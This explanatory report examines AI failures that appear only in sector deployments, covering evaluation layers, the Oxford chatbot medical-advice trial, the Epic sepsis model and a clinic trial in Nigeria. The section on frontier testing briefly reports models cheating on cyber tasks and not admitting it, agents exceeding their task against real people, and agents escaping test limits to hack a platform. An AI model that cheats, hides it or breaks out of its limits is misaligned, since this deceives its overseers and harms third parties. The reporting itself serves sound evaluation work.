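# AI failures that appear only in sector deployment, and who should test for them

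## What do frontier model evaluations test, and what lies outside them?

Frontier model evaluations test the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually shortly before or after their release. The companies that develop the models and a few government bodies run these tests. They look mainly for dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone break into a computer network or grow a virus), holes in the safeguards against misuse, and general tendencies such as deception.

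Most frontier models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out multi-step tasks. Hospitals, banks, energy companies and law firms now use them alongside older, narrower AI. Frontier evaluators do not look for some of the kinds of failure that followed, because these came from the setting, the connected software or the people involved. In such cases, the model may have worked much as it did in testing.

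### One model, many systems

The *base model* is the general-purpose model as its developer supplies it, before anyone builds a product on it. (Researchers also use the phrase more narrowly, for a model that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.) A *deployed system* is the model together with its prompts, data sources, software connections, settings, users and working procedures. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use.

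Suppose a hospital and a bank buy the same model. The hospital uses it to write up consultations from transcripts produced by speech recognition software. Standing instructions specify which headings to fill in, the draft goes into the patient's record, and a doctor has to read and sign it. The bank uses the model on its help desk, where it answers customers' questions by searching the bank's policy documents and may also have permission to freeze a card. The model can fail differently in each place. It might leave an allergy out of the hospital's notes, or quote a bank customer a fee from a document that the bank withdrew last year.

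Developers also package one model as more than one system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for a tendency of the model itself, but it would be a bad way to judge whether the product will help with a hazardous biology task, which depends on the safeguards Anthropic has put around the model.

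A model's test scores also depend on its *scaffold*, meaning the instructions and tools around it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, took one leading model and improved only its scaffold. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 records that success on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the text-processing budget that an unoptimised one needed. A laboratory score therefore applies to a model with a particular scaffold, and a hospital or bank will use a different one.

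### What the testers measure

A *central evaluator* is a body that tests models across all sectors. Examples are Britain's AI Security Institute, the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union's AI Office. The British institute's trends report covers two years of work on more than 30 models, mainly large language models. The institute uses automatically graded questions, long written tasks, simulated environments in which a model acts on its own, attacks by human experts, and controlled studies with human participants.

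In cybersecurity, the institute sets tasks such as finding a flaw in a piece of code, and grades each by the experience a person would need to do it. The best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete a task typically requiring ten years' experience.

The institute keeps two private question sets for chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms. The institute also measures *uplift*, or how much a model helps a person. Non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet.

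Tests of autonomy measure how much a model can do unaided. In late 2023, models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour; by mid-2025, they did so more than 40% of the time. Related tests cover the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power. The success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025.

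The institute's staff test safeguards by searching for *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In every system they have tried, they have found one that works across many kinds of malicious request. The search took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

These results cover models released up to October 2025 and understate what newer ones can do. The subjects that evaluators test have changed less. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of freely downloadable models with those of closed ones, and found the downloadable ones four to seven months behind. It also tested whether five models would cheat on cyber tasks. All five did, and most did not admit it when questioned, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). In August the institute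 disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most evaluation work by 1 October, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

CAISI, the American body, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and MeriTalk reported at the time that its director, Chris Fall, described the work in terms of "frontier AI and its national security implications". The agreements mainly cover evaluation before release, but Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* notes that they also support assessments after deployment.

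Laboratories report similar tests in their system cards. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran a suite of cyber tests that included ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz, had the independent evaluator METR test the models, and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Developers also report benchmarks of general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in coding, computer use, long office-type tasks, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. A buyer in a hospital or a law firm would probably find these results the most relevant ones available, but they only measure how a model performs on the tester's tasks with the tester's tools.

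When the UK government (2025) announced the trends report, it called the results "controlled tests, not real-world use". The AI Security Institute adds in an appendix that scores may not carry over to settings where delay, cost and "integration challenges" are factors.

### What evaluators can demand and what they must ask for

The AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on voluntary cooperation. In September 2026 it briefly lost access to new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House had asked the leading laboratories to withhold them from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, once the Trump administration had dropped the request, a reversal covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s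 testing of AI models* (2026). Earlier that month Chi Onwurah, the chair of a House of Commons committee, had written to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still sufficient. Her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked another company's platform.

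CAISI also tests by agreement. An executive order of June 2026 set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, but events that month raise doubts about how voluntary it is. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and that OpenAI limited a new model to approved customers at the administration's request. The government finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

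California, New York and Illinois impose duties on AI companies related to transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. Under California's law, SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check the claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines this approach.

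All these arrangements concern the companies that build frontier models. Most powers over the hospitals and banks that use the models belong to *sector regulators*, bodies with legal authority over a single field such as medicines, finance, energy or legal services.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

A scheme from Google DeepMind helps to place all this testing. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, start from an idea in safety engineering. Engineers once assessed each component of a plant separately and took the sum as an assessment of the whole. That does not work where software and people interact with a lot of freedom, because accidents can then arise from the interactions while every part does what it should. The group therefore divides evaluation into layers, each of which takes in more of the surroundings:

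- *Capability* evaluation examines the AI system and its technical parts: what it outputs, what data went into it, how well its filters work.
- *Human interaction* evaluation examines people using the system. Does it do its job at the point of use, for whom does it work well, and do people rely on it too much?
- *Systemic impact* evaluation examines the larger structures around it, from a clinic's provision of care up to a labour market.

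The paper's example is misinformation. A capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Testing whether anyone believes them takes a study with people, because belief depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output. The effect on public knowledge depends on factors such as whether there are trusted institutions that check facts. The boundaries between the layers are gradual, and testers can work at all of them at the same time.

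Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. They think model developers should be mainly responsible for testing capability, while application developers are best placed to study human interaction, and governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact. They add that outsiders may also be well placed to test high-stakes applications in particular fields.

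That survey is three years old, and central evaluators have changed what they test since then. The British institute's trends report includes large experiments on how far chatbots shift people's political views, trials that compared chatbots with internet search as a source of political knowledge, and a survey of 2,028 people in which a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked in the ways real users ask. This work studies human interaction, or something close to it, but the people in it are mostly members of the public talking to a general chatbot. No study in the trends report covers anyone like a doctor who signs a stack of AI-drafted notes at the end of a shift.

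The institute covers the systemic layer less evenly. Its work closest to a sector is an analysis of more than 1,000 finance-related connectors, pieces of software that let an AI model use outside tools. The institute sorted them by how much independence they would give a model, from reading data up to moving money, and found that the share of new ones able to carry out transactions grew between December 2024 and July 2025. This is a useful early sign of where agents are heading, but it rests on the publishers' public descriptions of their connectors, and the institute did not check whether the software did what they claimed. The analysis also does not show whether any agent moved the right sum to the right account.

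Central testing today therefore covers the capability layer in depth, the human interaction layer for some general uses, and a few parts of the systemic layer.

### Context, integration and user failures

The failures that testing of this kind can miss differ in where they start.

A *context failure* happens because the population, data or conditions differ from those in which the system was tested. For example, the hospital's note-taker might do well on recordings from quiet consulting rooms but make errors in an emergency department, where three people talk at once and the patient speaks a dialect that the recordings did not include.

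An *integration failure* arises where the model interacts with other software, data feeds, settings or procedures. For example, the model may draft a good note that the record system files under the wrong patient. Or a bank's search tool may still point to last year's fee folder, so the model accurately summarises outdated fees.

A *user failure* arises from what people ask, leave out, misread or fail to check. For example, a customer might not mention that an account is joint, or a doctor might sign a note without noticing that an allergy is missing. The term does not imply that the user is to blame. If the software shows a doctor forty drafts and a single button to approve them all, its designer is partly responsible for the oversight.

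Real cases often combine these, and some also involve a fault in the base model, such as a made-up fact that it would have produced for any customer.

The categories do not correspond exactly to Weidinger's layers, because the layers sort tests by what the tester examines, while the categories sort failures by where they begin. Capability tests would reveal some context failures if testers ran the model in other languages or on other groups of people. Tests for user failures need human participants. Integration failures are the hardest to assign to a layer. Weidinger and colleagues want systems tested at the point of use, such as in a hospital, and a trial there might well reveal a misfiled note. But the trial would have to run on the hospital's own record software with its own settings, which a central evaluator does not have.

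### Sector software with no frontier model in it

Much of the AI used in these fields contains no large language model. An electricity company may use one program to forecast demand and another to submit bids to the power market. A hospital may use a tool to score patients by their risk of getting worse, and a lender may use one to score applicants. These are typically small, specialised models that a vendor or the deployer has trained on data from the sector.

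Frontier evaluators never test such software. The British institute tests mainly general-purpose language models, and the American testing agreements are with companies that develop frontier models, so neither has a reason to contact the maker of a bidding program. Yet the program can fail in all the ways just described. A demand forecast built on mild winters can be badly wrong in a severe one (context), a bidding program can read a price feed in the wrong units (integration), and a control-room operator can mistake a forecast's central estimate for a guaranteed minimum (user). Weidinger and colleagues designed their layers for generative AI but say they may suit other kinds of AI too. For a bidding program, the systemic layer would include the market, where the bids of many such programs help to set the price.

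## How can a deployment failure be told apart from a model failure?

When a deployed system fails, an investigator can look for the cause by replacing either the model or its setting (the data, software and people around it) while keeping the other the same. If only one of these changes removes the failure, the cause probably lies in the part that was changed.

When a bank's AI help desk quotes last year's fee, an investigator can give the same model this year's fee document and repeat the customer's question. If the answer is now right, the model can do the task, and the problem was the document that the search tool supplied. She can then restore the old folder and try a rival model, which will probably quote the old fee too. Together, these two results indicate an integration failure. If the model instead had the right document but added up the monthly charges wrongly, the fault would be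 in the base model, because a model with better arithmetic would give the right total and tidying the folders would not help.

The distinction is less clear when changing either the model or the deployment would prevent the failure. A bank should delete an outdated document, but if it doesn't, a stronger model might notice last year's date on the document and warn the customer.

Keeping the model fixed is also harder than it sounds. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compares answers from the same versions of OpenAI's GPT through ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health (designed for health questions) and the API (used by software developers). The instructions, tools and safeguards around the model can differ between these routes, so a researcher who tests a model through the API may not be testing the system that patients use. Answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so an investigator who tries each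 change only once could easily mistake chance variation for a fix. For this reason, the study submitted each of 50 patient questions three times under each condition.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

A trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford illustrates the test. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) compared how well three language models handled medical scenarios alone with how well members of the public handled them with the models' help.

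Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions a patient in each scenario should consider. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain.

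The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined themselves as the patient in up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

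The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly, 600 times per model.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

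The failure to name conditions is fairly clearly a user failure. The same models succeeded with the full text and did much worse with a person in between, and the problem remained when the researchers swapped one model for another. For the course of action, the models alone chose wrongly about 44% of the time and their users about 56% of the time or slightly more, so most of that error was there before any user became involved.

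Information was lost in both directions between users and models. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of the conversations, far below the models' scores when tested alone, so the models were not getting all the information they needed from users. Only about half as many final answers included a relevant condition, so information from the models' replies was also being lost before users gave their answers.

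Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. In one published transcript, a participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

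The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it expanded on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In another case, the model gave a participant in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two users described the bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but only one wrote that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

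All the participants were acting out an illness. A person in real pain might describe it better, or worse.

### Newer models, and faults in the test itself

The trial ran between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. No one seems to have repeated it with real users and 2026 models, but newer studies are relevant to parts of it.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave the same 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and asked whether the patient needed emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models did no better overall, although reasoning models were better than earlier ones at recognising cases that needed only self-care. No users took part, so wrong advice about the level of care looks like a weakness of the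 models, which fits the Oxford result.

The test can also be at fault. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this study made the chatbot pick a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions. The paper reports a test on an asthma emergency in which only the answer format changed and the medical content stayed the same. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers rose from 0 to 25 with the same change. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

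The effect reversed when the team used the original study's 60 cases. Six models scored 81.8% in the original format and 78.7% when patient-style messages allowed a free-text answer. On the four clearest emergencies, 17% of answers in the original format were counted as too mild, compared with 50% of free-text answers. But all the free-text answers counted as too mild told the patient to get seen the same day, and graders had to put that advice in a category meant for care within 24 to 48 hours. It is unclear how many of those answers would have harmed anyone. An investigator should therefore also vary the test format before blaming the model or the setting.

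### Splitting the gap into parts

The Oxford result is an example of an *evaluation–deployment gap*, the difference between a system's score in testing and its performance in use. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, try to divide such a gap among its causes. They write it as a sum:

$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

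In this formula, *f* is the model, and *R_B* and *R_D* are its results on the benchmark (a standard test) and in deployment. Each *a* is an assumption built into the test, and Γ is the part of the gap that appears when that assumption stops holding. If *R* counts errors, a positive Γ means more errors in deployment.

In the Oxford team's direct test of the models, doctors had written the question, the model received everything in one message, and its answer counted as final. None of this holds when a patient uses a chatbot. Raman and colleagues relaxed the assumptions one after another:

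| Condition | Accuracy | Errors | Added errors (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the question, in one message | 95% | 5% | |
| Patients write the question, in one message | 83% | 17% | 12 points |
| Patients and model converse over several messages | 64% | 36% | 19 points |
| Patients make the final decision | 34% | 66% | 30 points |

The 12 and 19 points come from what Raman and colleagues call *task assumptions*, which concern whether the test resembles conversations in real use. Researchers can check these assumptions with conversation data alone, by comparing the test's prompts and responses with a sample from deployment and asking whether both could have come from the same probability distribution.

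The last 30 points come from *outcome assumptions*, which concern what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether the patient takes the advice. Transcripts cannot show this, so someone has to observe people making decisions. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap, and they propose testing in stages for the rest.

These figures are rough. By Bean and colleagues' own count, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. If we use 69% instead of 64%, the task assumptions account for 26 points and the decision for 35. Raman and colleagues also calculated the last share by subtraction, so it includes anything the earlier steps missed.

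The drop from 83% to 64% is odd, because a longer conversation gives users a chance to add symptoms. The models may have handled the extra messages badly, as in the two transcripts where they gave wrong suggestions alongside a correct one. If so, part of the 19-point drop reflects a weakness of the models. The decomposition sorts the gap by the kind of test that would reveal each part, but a single part can still have several causes.

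The share attributed to each step also depends on the order of the steps, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. If the human decision came first, participants would read the model's answer to the doctors' full scenario, which is right 95% of the time, and then make up their own minds. In the figures above, participants kept about 53% of the model's correct suggestions in their final answers (34 out of 64, if nobody found the answer unaided). At that rate, they would be right about 50% of the time. The total would still be 61 points, but the decision would account for 45 of them instead of 30, and the patients' wording and the conversation together for only 16.

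The shares change with the order of the steps because a person can only lose a correct answer that the model has given. The more correct answers are lost in the conversation, the fewer remain for the person to lose. Raman and colleagues write that the combined share of the task assumptions stays the same in any order. That is true if the two task steps are swapped, but not if the decision comes first.

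One way to get a single figure is to average over the possible orders. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) does this for changes in a model's data, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Applied to the two orders above, it would attribute about 37 points to the decision and about 24 to everything before it. This divides the total evenhandedly, but *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) warns that researchers who do not know the true causal structure have to guess what each partial change would look like, and a wrong guess can give a factor far too much weight.

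### When a user's omission is also the model's failure

Suppose a patient leaves out a symptom and the chatbot does not ask about it. Adam Mahdi, a senior member of the Oxford team, told Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) blames the models for the same result. It argues that they had enough knowledge to ask but no objective that made them do so, because training teaches a model to continue the text it is given, not to detect what is missing.

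Human doctors do not rely on patients to volunteer the right facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and an interview matched their final diagnosis.

The best evidence on whether a chatbot can do this interviewing comes from Google. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a symptom checker to Fitbit users and randomly assigned 13,917 of them to five versions, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the user led the conversation, as with ordinary consumer chatbots. In the other four, the instructions made the model ask for more information. Two of these covered the standard questions doctors learn in training, and two let the model choose its questions.

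The interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate, though it is unclear from the paper whether that is a relative increase or percentage points. Accuracy was 77.51% with the standard questions and 72.07% with the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance. An answer counted as accurate if the model's top five diagnoses included the one a participant reported receiving from a health professional, and fewer than a tenth of the participants reported one. The study also did not measure what people decided to do, so it is evidence about what users fail to tell the model but not about what they fail to take from its answers.

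Under the attribution test, new instructions are a change of setting because the prompts belong to the deployed system. But the developer controls those instructions, and the users only had to answer the questions. "User failure" is still a fair description of where the problem starts, but it does little to identify who could prevent it.

A change to the model can have a similar effect. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash to seek context, partly through reinforcement learning (training by reward). In a trial, 130 people asked both the tuned and original versions their own health questions, and rated the tuned one as more helpful and its questions as more relevant. The researchers measured preference, not accuracy, so this does not prove that the advice was better. But it suggests that a failure to ask for context can come from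 the model, in which case replacing the model could fix it.

Instructing a model to ask questions before giving advice may not ensure that it asks the most important ones. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models on four scripted patients, most of whom opened with a harmless-sounding complaint. Without special instructions, the models gave home-care advice before hearing anything further in 9 of 12 runs. An instruction to ask first reduced this to none. One of the patients was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, but also had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked this patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Four scripted patients are too few to give a reliable rate.

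The model and the user also both contribute to errors in the final decision. In the Oxford trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Users therefore chose little better than they would have by picking at random from the model's suggestions, most of which were wrong.

### A rule for sorting cases

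A workable rule has to record where a failure starts and, separately, what else could have prevented it:

1. Give the model complete and correct input under the conditions of its original testing, and repeat the test several times. If the model still fails, count the base model as a cause.
2. If it succeeds, bring back the parts of the deployment one at a time: the new population or conditions, the connected software and settings, and the users. The part that brings back the failure determines whether it is a context, integration or user failure.
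3. Swap in a better model and leave everything else in place. If the failure disappears, record the model as a contributing cause, even if the failure already has another label.
4. If several parts each bring the failure back, list them all. Give percentages only if someone has measured the steps in more than one order.

The table applies the rule to typical cases from the four sectors.

| Case | What the test would show | Class |
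|---|---|---|
| Health care: a risk score misses sick patients at a new hospital | The score still works on patients like those in its original tests | Context |
| Health care: a patient omits a symptom and a chatbot wrongly reassures them | The model is right when it has all the facts, and also when it interviews the patient | User, with the model and its instructions contributing |
| Finance: a trading program sends unwanted orders because of a wrong setting | The same program works with the right setting | Integration |
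| Energy: a demand forecast fails in an extreme freeze | The forecast is accurate in the kind of winter its developers tested | Context |
| Legal work: a lawyer files a document that cites invented cases | The model invents cases even when the request is clear, and a lawyer who looked them up would have found out | Base model and user |

For the risk score and the demand forecast, a new model trained on suitable data might also remove the failure. Both failures still count as "context" because the original model worked as its tests had shown, and someone then used it elsewhere. The legal case has two causes. A better model would invent fewer cases, and a lawyer without automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong) would catch more of the invented ones.

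After a real incident, investigators can seldom run all these steps, because the deployer's software or the model may have changed since. Hua and colleagues note that the name of the OpenAI model they tested does not refer to one fixed version. Investigators then have to judge from logs, documents and interviews what would have happened otherwise. They can do this with some confidence if a log shows the wrong file or setting. It is much harder with a user failure, because they have to guess what the person would have done with a better-designed system.

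## What has gone wrong in health care?

Health care is one of the better fields for studying deployment failures because hospitals record what happens to each patient, so researchers can later check what the software got right. The best-known case does not involve a language model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a program that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program, which was a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that adds up weighted facts from the patient's record.

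Epic had developed and tested the formula on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

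In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). The other figures follow by subtraction:

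| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

In 6,128 of the 6,971 stays with an alert (88%), the patient did not have sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one who did. Even the correct alerts seldom added much, because 660 of the 843 correctly flagged patients received antibiotics on time anyway. The other 183 were treated late, which is one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

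In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gives two reasons why Epic's own figures were so much better. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, which gives a model credit for predicting something the doctor already suspects. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined onset differently.

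The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders. In a later study, University of Michigan researchers also suspected that some of the data reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis, as the university reported in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Part of the problem was a context failure. Other hospitals that tested the model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions. But the questionable definition of sepsis was a fault in the original test, and it would have inflated the model's measured performance at any hospital.

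The Michigan study counted missed warnings and false alarms, not injuries. Doctors may have recognised many of the 1,709 cases themselves. Patients could have been harmed if staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance, or stopped paying attention to alerts after too many false ones, but the study did not measure either effect.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold does reduce false alarms, but it can only increase the number of missed cases.

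Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that Epic also adopted the current international definition of sepsis. The new model uses a more flexible statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That was about twice the old version's share, but most alerts were still false.

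With the same software, the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. In August 2025 Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

### A hospital that got good results from the same model

MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, used the original Epic model in its emergency department and improved care with it.

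Its staff first ran the model for nine months without showing anyone the alerts. A 2021 presentation for the Ohio Hospital Association gives the results. At the threshold the team had in mind, the model would have flagged 1,644 emergency visits. Among patients with a suspected infection, it caught 89.5% of those who later died or spent three days in intensive care. This figure does not contradict the 33% that the model caught in the Michigan study, which covered different patients and measured a different outcome.

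The team also asked whether the alerts would come early enough to help. In 53.6% of cases, the alert came before the patient received antibiotics, so staff had time to act sooner. Only 27% of the alerts were correct.

MetroHealth then ran a randomised trial with 598 patients, which Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues published in *Critical Care Medicine*. For one group, the alert went to the emergency department's doctors and pharmacists, while the other group received usual care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those who received usual care. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, by Siwicki, reports that harmful interventions, such as too much antibiotic or intravenous fluid, did not increase.

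This was one trial in one emergency department, but it suggests a rather inaccurate model can be useful if the hospital fits it to a specific job. MetroHealth chose its own threshold, measured how much time the alerts would save, and involved the people who prepare the drugs. Using the model in an emergency department probably helped too. Wong and colleagues suggest that the newer Epic model is better at finding infections patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital, and the same may have been true of the old one.

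### Advice that health workers liked

Language models raise a different difficulty because people have to judge their advice for themselves. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested such advice at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Kopka and colleagues had tested 22 ChatGPT models on advice about where to seek care, and o1-mini did best.

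The trial included 660 patients and 21 community health workers, who have three years' training and are often the main providers in poorer areas. Each patient went through the following steps:

1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan, with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment.
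4. The patient could have extra laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, depending on symptoms, age and sex.
5. The doctor compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one the model had influenced.

A software error spoiled the random ordering of the plans in the first weeks, so the doctors' ratings come from the 491 patients seen after the fix.

Health workers responded to the model's advice by changing the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of cases they said the model had helped them give better care, and they reported an error by the model in only 0.5%.

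The doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans. With the model's advice, that share was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38.3%. The number of tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

The laboratory results show whether the changes in testing reached the right people:

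| Condition | Change in tests after advice | Positive results among those tests | Share of all patients with a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 31 removed | 1 | 2.6% |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 added | 1 | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 27 added | 1 | 10.9% |

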